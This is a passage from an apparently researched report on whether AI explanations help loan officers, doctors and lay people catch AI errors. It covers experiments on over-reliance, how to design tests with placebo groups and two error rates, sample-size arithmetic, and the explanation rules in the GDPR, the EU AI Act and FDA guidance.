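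A smaller experiment with 27 people shows the effect of explanations on these puzzles more clearly. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, which was either text from an LLM or a heat map. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61. The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 without improving their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

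The logic result needs to be replicated, because each group had only 20 people. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected mistakes, which looks like a copying error. Separate comparisons between the groups support the gain in accuracy, which makes it more secure than the evidence that explanations helped people catch mistakes. Even in the best group, people left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

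A reader can judge an argument about a logic question from the question alone, but a loan file can't show whether the applicant would repay. The result is more encouraging for settings such as a welfare office, where a claimant could compare an LLM's explanation of a rule with the rule itself and the documents she sent in.

### Lenders who choose not to look

The experiments above gave people an explanation and studied what they did with it. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) instead let people decide whether they wanted one. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender, and their choices could determine who received real loans of $10,000. According to *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), each of the 2,512 participants saw pairs of unemployed borrowers, one with a predicted default risk below 10% and the other above 90%. They could follow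 the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or overrule it and approve both.

*Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, reports that some participants received a fixed $0.50 bonus, while others received $1 if the loan was repaid. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to want the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

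Chan also ran a version that replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even (Chan, 2025, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*). The difference between the two bonus groups almost disappeared. This suggests that some people wanted the profitable recommendation without finding out whether it was discriminatory, and were not just saving time.

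Explanations did change some decisions. When they showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. These figures imply an increase from about 18% to 26%, so roughly three quarters still followed the AI after learning that race and gender had affected its prediction.

Explanations may expose less unfairness than people hope. A loan officer sees many cases and could notice a pattern that an applicant with only her own letter would miss, but has less reason to look for it if it is profitable. Even a reader who looks for discrimination may miss it when the model uses an input that stands in for a trait such as sex. For example, an explanation might say that an applicant's university raised her risk score without mentioning that it was a women's college.

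Some loan officers could do little about an unfair decision even if they noticed it. Recruiting News Network's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI Generated Decisions* describes researchers who followed a large German bank from 2019 to 2025. An AI system there made loan decisions automatically. Loan officers could not override them but had to justify them to customers, using a few bullet points from the system. At such a bank, an explanation may help an officer defend an unfair refusal, but the officer can't reverse it.

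Other participants in Chan's experiment did not accept ignorance as an excuse. They could pay to reduce the bonus of someone who had followed a biased recommendation, and they imposed penalties 51% higher on people who had chosen not to find out about the bias. An explanation that nobody opens may do little for the applicant, but a record that the bank ignored it could still matter to people who later judge the bank.

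Chan's explanations used SHAP, not an LLM. But participants had to decide whether to look at an explanation before seeing any of its text, so better writing could have changed their decision only if they expected it. The larger uncertainty is whether real loan officers would behave the same way. They have more money at stake than a $1 bonus, but they may also fear the consequences of discriminating. Moral discomfort can't fully explain why participants skipped the explanations, since many with a fixed bonus skipped them too.

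A second experiment found another reason why people skip explanations. Participants judged a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, and said how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year gap in the borrower's employment was the cause. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the label, they would now know that the AI had misread it. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. When participants were guided through the reasoning, the amount rose by 23.7%.

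The refused applicant whose record includes another customer's missed payments is in a similar position. She has more to gain than anyone from learning that those payments raised her score, because she knows they aren't hers. But she may not realise this, and could decide that the explanation isn't worth asking for.

### Why people follow explanations or avoid them

One proposed mechanism is that people treat fluent writing as evidence. In the 2025 version of the screening study, evaluators agreed with GPT-4 more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the criteria. Kim and colleagues' finding about contradictions and the lay ratings that Feustel and colleagues collected also fit this mechanism. But Marusich and colleagues' extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance the most, as they should have if persuasive language were what mattered. Readers seem to respond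 more to how coherent an explanation is than to how forcefully it argues.

Another possible cause of the extra agreement is mental load. People with too much to process may let the AI's reasons replace their own, and an explanation gives them more to read. Lane and Boussioux say their evaluators worked under a high load. This is plausible for people reading long applications, although each evaluator made only 13 decisions on average. The experiment compared kinds of AI help, not amounts of work, so it can't show that load caused the extra agreement.

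The effort of checking an explanation accounts for more of the results. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* discusses an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the explanation was as hard as doing the reading task without the AI, and people accepted the AI's decision instead. Vasconcelos, a researcher quoted in the article, says people are more likely to engage with an explanation if it is simpler than the task.

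On this account, explanations should help most when readers can easily check them. They helped most on logic questions, where the argument was in front of the reader, and didn't help on visual puzzles, where people had to match words to shapes. In the screening study, reasons increased agreement about matters of opinion, which evaluators could not look up, but not about matters of fact. The account doesn't explain why experts' explanations of the logic questions helped much less than the LLM's, since readers could check those too. The experiments also differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't show how much the difficulty of checking mattered.

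The evidence for motivated avoidance is stronger in one respect. Chan assigned the bonuses at random, so the difference in how often people looked must be due to either the difference in pay or chance. But people avoid an explanation before they read it, so making the text simpler or easier to check will not prevent this. A loan officer who earns more by not knowing may not open even a one-line explanation.

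## How to test explanations under realistic conditions

Many developers judge an LLM's explanations by the quality of the text, as Explingo does, which costs less than an experiment with loan officers or patients. But a high score doesn't mean people will decide better after reading the text. To find that out, a developer has to give people cases to decide, including some that the AI gets wrong, and compare the decisions of people who read the explanation with the decisions of people who didn't.

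### High marks for text, no better decisions

Lukassen and colleagues began with a process for writing explanations that had already earned high marks. In earlier work, LLMs had rated its output between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The new study used it to explain forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, and tested whether the text helped readers with several tasks. The readers were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the same two LLMs that had written the explanations. They always had the SHAP values as well, so the explanation was the only difference between the columns:

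| Task | Correct without the explanation | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off a forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how a forecast changes when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error of a new forecast after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful gain. In the experiment with corrupted inputs, the explanations halved the share of unreliable forecasts that readers recognised.

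The remaining experiment repeated the first task with a placebo control, an explanation of a different week's forecast. Accuracy was 47.9% among readers who saw the correct explanation, 45.8% among those who saw the placebo and 45.0% among those who saw no explanation. Average confidence in the three groups was 3.95, 3.90 and 3.81 out of 5, respectively. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that confidence rose because there was text to read, regardless of its content.

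The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The rise in confidence with the wrong week's text narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). In the first experiment, even the real explanations did not raise confidence significantly compared with the same data alone. The two experiments also gave different results for what seems to be the same condition. With the explanation and all the data, the LLMs were right 39.2% of the time in one and 47.9% in the other, a larger gap than any difference in the table.

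The study's 2,730 judgements also come from only two LLMs looking at 60 weeks in one home.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested how well LLMs can replace human participants in studies of explanations. They adapted five published studies for 14 LLMs that can read images, then checked whether the LLMs ranked the kinds of explanation in the same order as people had. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse, was 0.65, ranging from 0.31 for the weakest model to 0.88 for the best.

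This is less impressive than it sounds because three of the five studies ranked only three options, and a random ordering of three options has a positive correlation with the true one half the time. One of those three studies tested how people used an AI's advice by comparing no advice, advice with similar examples, and advice with the important features highlighted. Four of the 14 models ranked these conditions in the same order as the human results. The ranking used overall accuracy, so even a perfect match would not show how people respond to wrong advice.

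Kenny and colleagues compare the LLMs to badly calibrated thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer. The order is sure to be right if

|error for A − error for B| < |true difference between A and B|

Suppose people accept wrong advice 50% of the time without an explanation and 60% of the time with one. An LLM that gives 70% and 80% is 20 points too high both times, but it correctly indicates that the explanation increases acceptance. If it gave 70% and 65% instead, its average error would be smaller, but it would wrongly indicate that the explanation reduces acceptance.

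LLMs can easily make errors too large for them to stand in for people in tests of explanations. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) compared LLMs with people in a study who read the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. In their main comparison, the best LLM's estimates of how often people relied on the AI were off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of the differences between subjects, such as maths and law, were off by 8.3 points, while an assumption of no differences would have been off by only 4.6. Wang and Hu tested open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so a leading model might do better.

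Simulated users can also make a chatbot look better than it is. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users are easier to satisfy than real ones and give much more positive feedback. A refused applicant may be upset, leave out important facts or misunderstand the reply, and a chatbot tested only with cooperative simulated users may handle her badly.

Kenny and colleagues don't expect their method to replace user testing. Its best use is before a human test, to drop weak designs cheaply.

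### The model's score and its users' score

Testing the LLM without users is also misleading, because a model that does well alone may not help the people who use it. Bean and colleagues found this with medical scenarios.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured this kind of gap on 396 questions about maths, physics and moral judgements. When the LLM saw the whole question and answered with one letter, as is usual in benchmarks, its accuracy differed by an average of 21 percentage points from that of people who chatted with it about the same questions. When the LLM could answer freely, the difference was still 10 points.

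The choice of model also mattered less when people used the models. On its own, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than a small Llama model, but people using GPT-4o scored only 5 to 9 points higher than people using Llama. The gap shrank because users sometimes described the questions ambiguously, which limited GPT-4o, and sometimes caught mistakes, which helped Llama more because it made more of them. A hospital therefore can't assume that its patients will benefit from a better model as much as the benchmark scores suggest.

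An LLM may give different advice in conversation than when asked directly. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers asked an LLM directly how much of £97 to donate to charity, and it chose the full amount all 20 times. When it suggested an amount to real people in a chat, the average was £36.70.

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of advice without a conversation. In the trial, 600 people in Germany read about a real patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. Ada's advice raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, fairly close to the 70% it had scored alone in earlier work. With ChatGPT's advice, accuracy went from 54.8% to 54.2%.

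People became more cautious after seeing ChatGPT's advice, which the average doesn't show. They recognised fewer of the cases that needed only self-care (8.1%, down from 16.3%) and more of the emergencies (90.9%, up from 68.2%), though the second change could be due to chance. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so the trial can't show what happens when a patient forgets to mention one. A hospital that plans to offer a chat should therefore test it with people who type in the symptoms themselves.

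### Who takes part and what they do

A bank needs to test its explanations separately with loan officers and applicants, because officers use them to decide whether to follow the AI's recommendation, while applicants use them to decide whether to appeal and on what grounds. A false reason can harm an applicant even when the refusal is correct, so the applicants' test should include correct refusals with false reasons.

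The bank also has to know which recommendations were wrong. It can rarely learn this from refused loans, so it can use past loans that it made, along with files in which staff later found a mistake, such as missed payments that belonged to another customer.

Officers should work at their normal pace, with the documents and number of files they would have on an ordinary day. An officer with an hour to spare may check every sentence against the bank statements, but she may not do the same with 30 files waiting.

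Officers should also be free to ignore the explanation. In Chan's lending experiment, fewer than half of participants chose to see one. If the bank makes everyone read the text, it measures an effect that many officers will never experience. When the bank calculates each group's results, it should include officers who didn't open the explanation, because leaving them out would remove the least interested readers from only one side of the comparison.

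Real stakes are harder to reproduce. Kopka and colleagues paid an extra €0.06 for a correct final decision, and Chang and colleagues paid $0.10 per correct answer. These bonuses give people a reason to try, but they don't reproduce the worry of having a lump in your own neck. Only a supervised trial with real cases can include that worry.

### Four groups

The bank then assigns the officers at random to four groups:

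| Group | What officers see in addition to the file |
|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing |
| AI alone | The recommendation |
| AI with explanation | The recommendation and the LLM's explanation |
| AI with placebo | The recommendation and text of similar length that gives no relevant information |

The difference between the second and third groups is the effect of adding the explanation. Suh and colleagues note that studies of narrated explanations in high-stakes fields often lack convincing evidence that the text helps users detect more errors than they would with the AI's output alone. Comparing these groups with the one that works without AI shows whether the bank should use the system at all.

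The placebo group shows whether the explanation's content matters. If the placebo and the real explanation make officers accept wrong recommendations equally often, correcting the details of the explanation probably won't solve the problem. If only the real explanation helps officers tell right recommendations from wrong ones, they are using its content.

Lukassen and colleagues' placebo would not work well here, because an officer would notice a debt ratio that belongs to another applicant. A better placebo might be a statement that the system "compared the application with the bank's lending criteria and assessed the overall level of risk". The bank should use it only with past cases and tell the officers about it afterwards.

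The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. "Because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when it was large. People may examine reasons more carefully when more is at stake, so a test with trivial stakes could exaggerate how well empty explanations persuade people.

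### Two error rates

For each group, the bank calculates

over-reliance = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ wrong recommendations shown

under-reliance = right recommendations rejected ÷ right recommendations shown

Here is an invented result for 100 decisions in each of two groups:

| | AI alone | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 64 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
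| Under-reliance | 20% | 12.5% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 70% |
| Correct decisions | 76% | 76% |

The explanation led officers to accept six more wrong recommendations and six more right ones, so the total number of correct decisions stayed the same. If the bank looked only at that total, it would conclude that the explanation made no difference.

Reporting only over-reliance would be just as misleading, because an explanation so confusing that officers rejected every recommendation would reduce over-reliance to zero. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests of people who work with AI must measure together how well they catch errors and how well they leave correct output alone.

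How often people reject correct AI advice can't be worked out from how often they follow wrong advice, because the same people can do badly on both. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections with a pretend AI that was right 86% of the time. The students were the most likely to follow the AI when it was wrong and also the most likely to stick with their own wrong diagnosis when the AI was right.

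A loan officer who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) deals with this by asking people for their own answer first and counting only the cases where it differs from the AI's. But answering first may change how people treat the advice, and many officers won't do so in practice. Another way to estimate the effect of the advice is to compare error rates with those of the group without AI. If 30% of officers make a certain mistake unaided and 50% make it when the AI recommends it, the advice accounts for about 20 percentage points.

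Researchers also need to state the denominator of each rate they report. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that the AI misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with a correct answer. If the AI was also right in most of those cases, it had few chances to mislead anyone, and the low rate is only weak evidence of people's good judgement.

The two rates are hard to apply to a chat, where an LLM's answer might include arguments for both sides, or a user might accept its argument but reject its conclusion. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by whether the user achieved her goal. If a refused applicant asks a chatbot about her refusal letter, for example, testers could record whether she appeals on the right grounds. Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend planting errors and tracking whether users check them, such as by opening a source.

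### How many decisions the test needs

Suppose officers accept 50% of wrong recommendations from the AI alone, and the bank wants to be able to detect a rise to 60% with the explanation. The number of wrong recommendations needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.50, p₂ is 0.60 and p̄ is their average, 0.55. The 1.96 limits the chance of detecting a difference when there is none to 5%. The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The bracket comes to about 1.968, its square is 3.873, and dividing by 0.10² gives 387.3. The bank therefore needs 388 decisions about wrong recommendations in each group.

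Only wrong recommendations count towards this total. If the system errs 5% of the time, the bank needs 388 ÷ 0.05 = 7,760 decisions per group, or 31,040 for all four groups. At 20 files a day, that is 1,552 days of officers' time. Detecting a rise of 5 points instead of 10 would take about four times as many decisions.

Published experiments are often smaller than this. In the skin study, 623 lay people, about 312 per group, each saw two wrong predictions. With groups that small, it is unsurprising that the extra 6.5-point loss with the LLM's explanations was not statistically significant.

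The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent, which they aren't if the same officer makes several of them. Someone who trusts the AI on one file will probably trust it on the next. A standard correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of wrong recommendations each officer sees and r is the correlation between one officer's decisions. With 10 wrong recommendations each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8. The bank then needs about 1,086 wrong-advice decisions per group, from 109 officers. It should also use many different files, because 1,086 decisions about the same 10 files mostly reveal how people respond to those 10.

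When a developer wants to show that an explanation is safe, a test with 30 people will probably find "no significant increase" in over-reliance even if there is a large one, so this standard rewards developers for running small tests. A better standard is to set the largest increase the bank would tolerate and require the test to rule out anything larger. If the limit is 5 percentage points and people accept wrong advice 50% of the time with or without the explanation, the test needs about 1,240 independent decisions about wrong advice per group for an 80% chance of passing, with a one-sided 5% error limit.

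### Adding extra errors

A test costs less if it shows people more wrong recommendations. If half are wrong, 776 decisions per group are enough. Some extra errors may be unavoidable, and a test with none can't measure over-reliance. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes a trial on strep throat with 121 healthcare providers in which the AI's advice was meant to be correct, so the trial could not show what they would do with wrong advice.

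People behave differently when an AI is often wrong. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, had 208 people look for a perfect letter T among similar shapes. A simulated AI drew a box around the shape it identified as the T, and was right between 50% and 95% of the time, depending on the group. Sometimes there was no T and the AI boxed another shape. People nearly always noticed these errors when the AI was often wrong, but missed significantly more of them when it was right 95% of the time, although they only had to look inside the box.

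A test with extra errors could therefore make officers look more careful than they will be at work. The size of this bias is uncertain. In Matzen and colleagues' next experiment, the AI was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and the number of errors people caught did not differ significantly between these levels. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 participants first saw an AI make errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. Those who saw more errors were then willing to pay less for its help, which is consistent with the first experiment.

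The mix of cases in a test can also affect people's answers. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that participants' answers in a face-matching task became biased when few of the pairs showed different people. A bank that adds wrong refusals to a test should therefore keep the overall share of refusals close to normal.

A reasonable compromise is to make 20% of recommendations wrong, which requires 1,940 decisions per group before any correction for repeated decisions by the same officer. The bank can also run a smaller test at the real error rate to see whether officers become less careful. The most realistic design gives each officer 20 files, one of which has a wrong recommendation, so errors are rare and each is reviewed by a different officer. This design needs 388 officers per group, who make 7,760 decisions in total, so it doesn't make the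 test any smaller.

The errors should be ones the system really makes, because invented errors may be too easy to spot. The explanations should come from the LLM the bank will use. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows another way to find real errors. The researchers selected 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, and it was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people the AI's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, with no significant gain when it was wrong. However, this method misses errors the AI makes with high confidence, for which an LLM may write the most convincing explanations.

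### After release

Even a good test covers a limited set of users and cases. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes how developers tested medical chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India with simulated patients. Local teams checked the simulated patients, which the developers had based on real conversations. The paper still says that monitoring after release is necessary, because real conversations are longer and more varied than simulated ones.

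Counting how often users agree with the AI is easy, but it doesn't show whether they should have agreed. The review that described the strep throat trial also discusses 102,059 online appointments in which doctors saw the AI's suggested diagnoses before choosing one themselves. They chose one of the AI's suggestions 84.2% of the time. That figure would be high whether the AI was excellent or the doctors followed it without thinking.

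To measure how often officers catch the AI's errors, a bank can have experienced staff review a random sample of decisions without seeing the AI's recommendation or explanation. If the system errs 5% of the time, a review of 1,000 decisions should include about 50 errors, and the bank can count how many the original officers caught. It can also put past files with known errors into officers' queues, as long as the officers have agreed and no real applicant's decision depends on the result.

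The bank should repeat its tests when it changes the LLM, the prompt or the risk model. Simulated users are more useful here than in the original test, because the bank can treat a sudden change in their results as a sign to run another test with people. Even if the simulated results don't change, the bank should review real decisions.

### What to report

Medical researchers have agreed checklists for reporting studies of AI. CONSORT-AI (2020) extends the standard checklist for randomised trials with items on which version of the AI was used, how its output contributed to decisions, and the results of analysing its errors. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early tests in real clinics, including how often users agreed with the system and why they did not follow its advice when they disagreed. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers research on LLMs in healthcare, and CHART (2025) covers studies of chatbots that give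 health advice.

These checklists make a study easier to judge, but a badly designed study can follow them too. A trial of explanations should also report both reliance rates for each group, the number of wrong recommendations and distinct cases, the error rate that participants saw, and the full text of the explanations and placebos. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a finding of "no effect" is based on 1,000 wrong recommendations or 20.

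Researchers should also publish the raw counts and, where privacy allows, the data. Kopka and colleagues registered their trial in advance and followed the CONSORT checklist, but some of their figures for right and wrong advice don't add up. They report that 38 of 52 people who started with a wrong answer and got correct advice from ChatGPT switched to the right one, but they give this as 57% instead of 73%. For Ada, they count 170 people who started wrong and got correct advice, although their accuracy figures imply that only about 141 started wrong. Readers can spot these mistakes because the paper gives the counts, but they would need the data to correct them.

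## What the law requires of an explanation

A bank misleads a refused applicant if it sends her a convincing letter with the wrong reasons, but whether it has broken the law depends on which rule applies. European data protection law and US credit law both require the real reasons. The EU's AI Act requires "clear and meaningful" explanations but does not specify how accurate they must be. US guidance on medical software is mostly about whether a doctor can check a recommendation, which is sometimes possible even when the explanation is unfaithful.

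### A €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The customer, called CK in court papers, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The credit agency challenged the order in court, arguing that it could withhold the rest as a trade secret.

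The company had already told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score. But the score suggested that her credit was very good. A court in Vienna saw clear signs that the information was false, and asked the EU's highest court what CK was entitled to know.

Her claim rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), held that this requires explaining the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, because people cannot properly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

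The words "actually applied" matter most here. If the phone company had acted on a different profile from the one CK received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it produced that other profile. Even a clear description of the equal weighting would not have been enough, because that calculation would not have been the one that led the company to refuse her the contract.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to hand over its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a year's worth of scores to check them against. The Court of Justice held that neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

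### What this means for a letter written by an LLM

Most applicants can't read a table of SHAP values, so the ruling gives banks a reason to use an LLM. But the LLM's explanation also has to be true. The income letter in the earlier example said the applicant's income had counted against her, when it had in fact lowered her risk score. The letter is easy to understand, but it would not meet the Court's standard because it describes a principle the bank's model never applied.

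A bank that lets an LLM make the decision can't rely on the LLM's own account of its reasons. The bank would come closer to what the judges suggested if it reran the application with a lower debt ratio and reported the result.

Even a faithful letter may leave out too much. Van den Bulck and colleagues print a loan refusal letter, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, that passed all their checks. It tells the applicant that his predicted risk was 70%, that the limit was 25%, and that the main problem was the length of the loan, which was 48 months compared with an average of about 18 among approved applicants. It adds that his credit history helped him. The letter covers the three most important factors and one other, but the Court wants people to be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. A bank could add a complete list of the inputs below the letter. It could also tell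 the applicant whether a shorter loan would have been approved, which the letter doesn't say.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must get enough information to check whether the explanation was accurate. The Court of Justice didn't give her a general right to the material the expert had listed, but it confirmed that people can see their own data and check that the data are correct. Our refused applicant would then find another customer's missed payments in her file, but that wouldn't tell her whether the letter described the model correctly.

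A court or regulator is better placed to find out. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the European court held that EU law does not allow such a rule. But few people will go to court over a letter that seems reasonable. CK first won in an Austrian court in October 2019, and the European ruling came more than five years later.

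The GDPR right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might argue that a loan officer made the decision. The Court of Justice partly closed that gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A decision by an officer who really weighs the whole file may still fall outside the rule.

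*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) reports that scholars have disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a full right to explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in its introductory recitals. The 2025 ruling strongly supports those who think it does, since the judges refer to "a genuine right to an explanation".

### Three articles of the AI Act

The *EU AI Act* (2024) adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include stand-alone systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices.

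| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider, which supplies the system | Output that the organisation using the system can interpret, with instructions | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for those in products |
| 14 | The provider | A design that lets people oversee the system and override it | Same as Article 13 |
| 86 | The deployer, such as a bank using the system | An explanation to the person affected | 2 August 2026 |

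Article 13 requires the instructions to be correct as well as clear. But they are written for the bank, and correct instructions don't guarantee that each letter to an applicant is correct. The provider must also describe the system's ability to produce information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

Article 14 is the only one of the three that deals with over-reliance. It requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. But being aware of a bias doesn't prevent it. Doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when an LLM gave them wrong advice. The EU has also weakened a related duty. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to support them in learning.

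Article 86 gives the person affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it can apply when a loan officer decides on the basis of a score. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Article 86 doesn't explicitly require the explanation to be faithful to the model. A bank might argue that a clear account of what its loan officer considered is enough. Courts may well be stricter, since the Court of Justice has already interpreted "meaningful" in the GDPR to require an explanation of the principles actually applied. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* treats the GDPR's similar language as an important guide to the explanations required by the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, though it acknowledges that not everyone agrees.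 The same reasoning could extend to Article 86.

Patients get less from Article 86 than borrowers do. The article covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a program that is high-risk because it is part of a medical device is not covered. A patient whose tumour such a program classified as malignant would have to rely on the GDPR, medical law or her doctor for an explanation.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

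The European Union's amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed many of the Act's duties before they were due to start in August 2026. It moved the dates for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14. It didn't amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX and contains the right to an explanation. It also kept 2 August 2026 as the general start date, so that right formally applies now.

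In practice, it may help almost nobody yet. The Omnibus also rewrote Article 111(2), which protects systems already in use. For high-risk systems put on the market or into service before the Chapter III rules start, the Act applies to operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. The definition of an operator, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes deployers.

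The Chapter III rules apply to stand-alone credit models from 2 December 2027. Read literally, Article 111(2) therefore exempts every bank whose model is in use before then, including from Article 86, until the model's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

That reading is open to doubt. The Omnibus explains the exemption mainly as a way to give providers more time and spare existing systems new requirements and certification, none of which a bank needs in order to explain a refusal. It would also be odd to let a right begin in August 2026 if almost nobody could use it until December 2027. But the text refers to the whole regulation, not just Chapter III, and banks could also point out that the rule classifying these systems as high-risk is in the postponed chapter. Until a court or new legislation settles the question,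 a refused applicant has a more secure claim under the GDPR if the decision was automated.

### Medical software that doctors can check

In the US, an explanation can help determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describes how the agency interprets them.

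To meet the fourth criterion, software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA suggests telling the professionals in plain language which inputs the software uses, how its developers built and tested it, what data they used, and what is known or missing about the patient. This advice applies even if the software is complex or proprietary.

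The other criteria exclude many of the systems discussed so far. Software that analyses a medical image is a device no matter how well it explains its output. A photograph taken for another reason also counts as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, so the mole classifier would be a device. The fourth criterion matters more for an LLM that reads symptoms, notes and test results.

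Such an LLM could meet this requirement in some cases. One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatments for kidney failure, names the clinical guidelines behind them, and shows how the patient's details match the criteria. If an LLM did this, a doctor could check the list against the guidelines. Even if the LLM had arrived at its list in some other way, making its explanation unfaithful, she would still have good grounds for her decision if the guidelines supported it.

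Checking a recommendation is harder when it comes from patterns in data. In another of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails the fourth criterion because doctors don't know exactly which inputs it considers, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables influenced the recommendation. A developer could ask an LLM to explain which variables mattered, and it might cite breast density and family history. If the LLM had only the recommendation, its explanation would be a guess, and doctors still wouldn't know what had influenced the software.

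A developer that builds on a commercial LLM may also be unable to describe the model's training data. This isn't necessarily disqualifying, because the FDA accepts other approaches if they let doctors review the basis for a recommendation. Clinical test results and traceable sources would be much better evidence than the LLM's own account of its reasoning.

The FDA's guidance warns that automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss something because the software didn't mention it. The FDA expects the problem to be worse in emergencies, so software for time-critical decisions can't meet the fourth criterion. But doctors may not check the software's advice even when they have time. In an experiment described earlier, physicians gave up most of their right answers when an LLM's wrong answer came with a supporting citation, which is the kind of source the FDA wants them to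 have.

This gives developers an incentive to write explanations that make their software look easy to review. A developer may then conclude that the software isn't a device and never submit it to the FDA, the regulator best placed to ask whether the explanation misleads doctors. The criterion makes this easier because it concerns what the software is *intended* to enable.

The 2026 version is also more lenient toward software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A doctor using it may see one diagnosis and the case for it, with no alternatives to compare.

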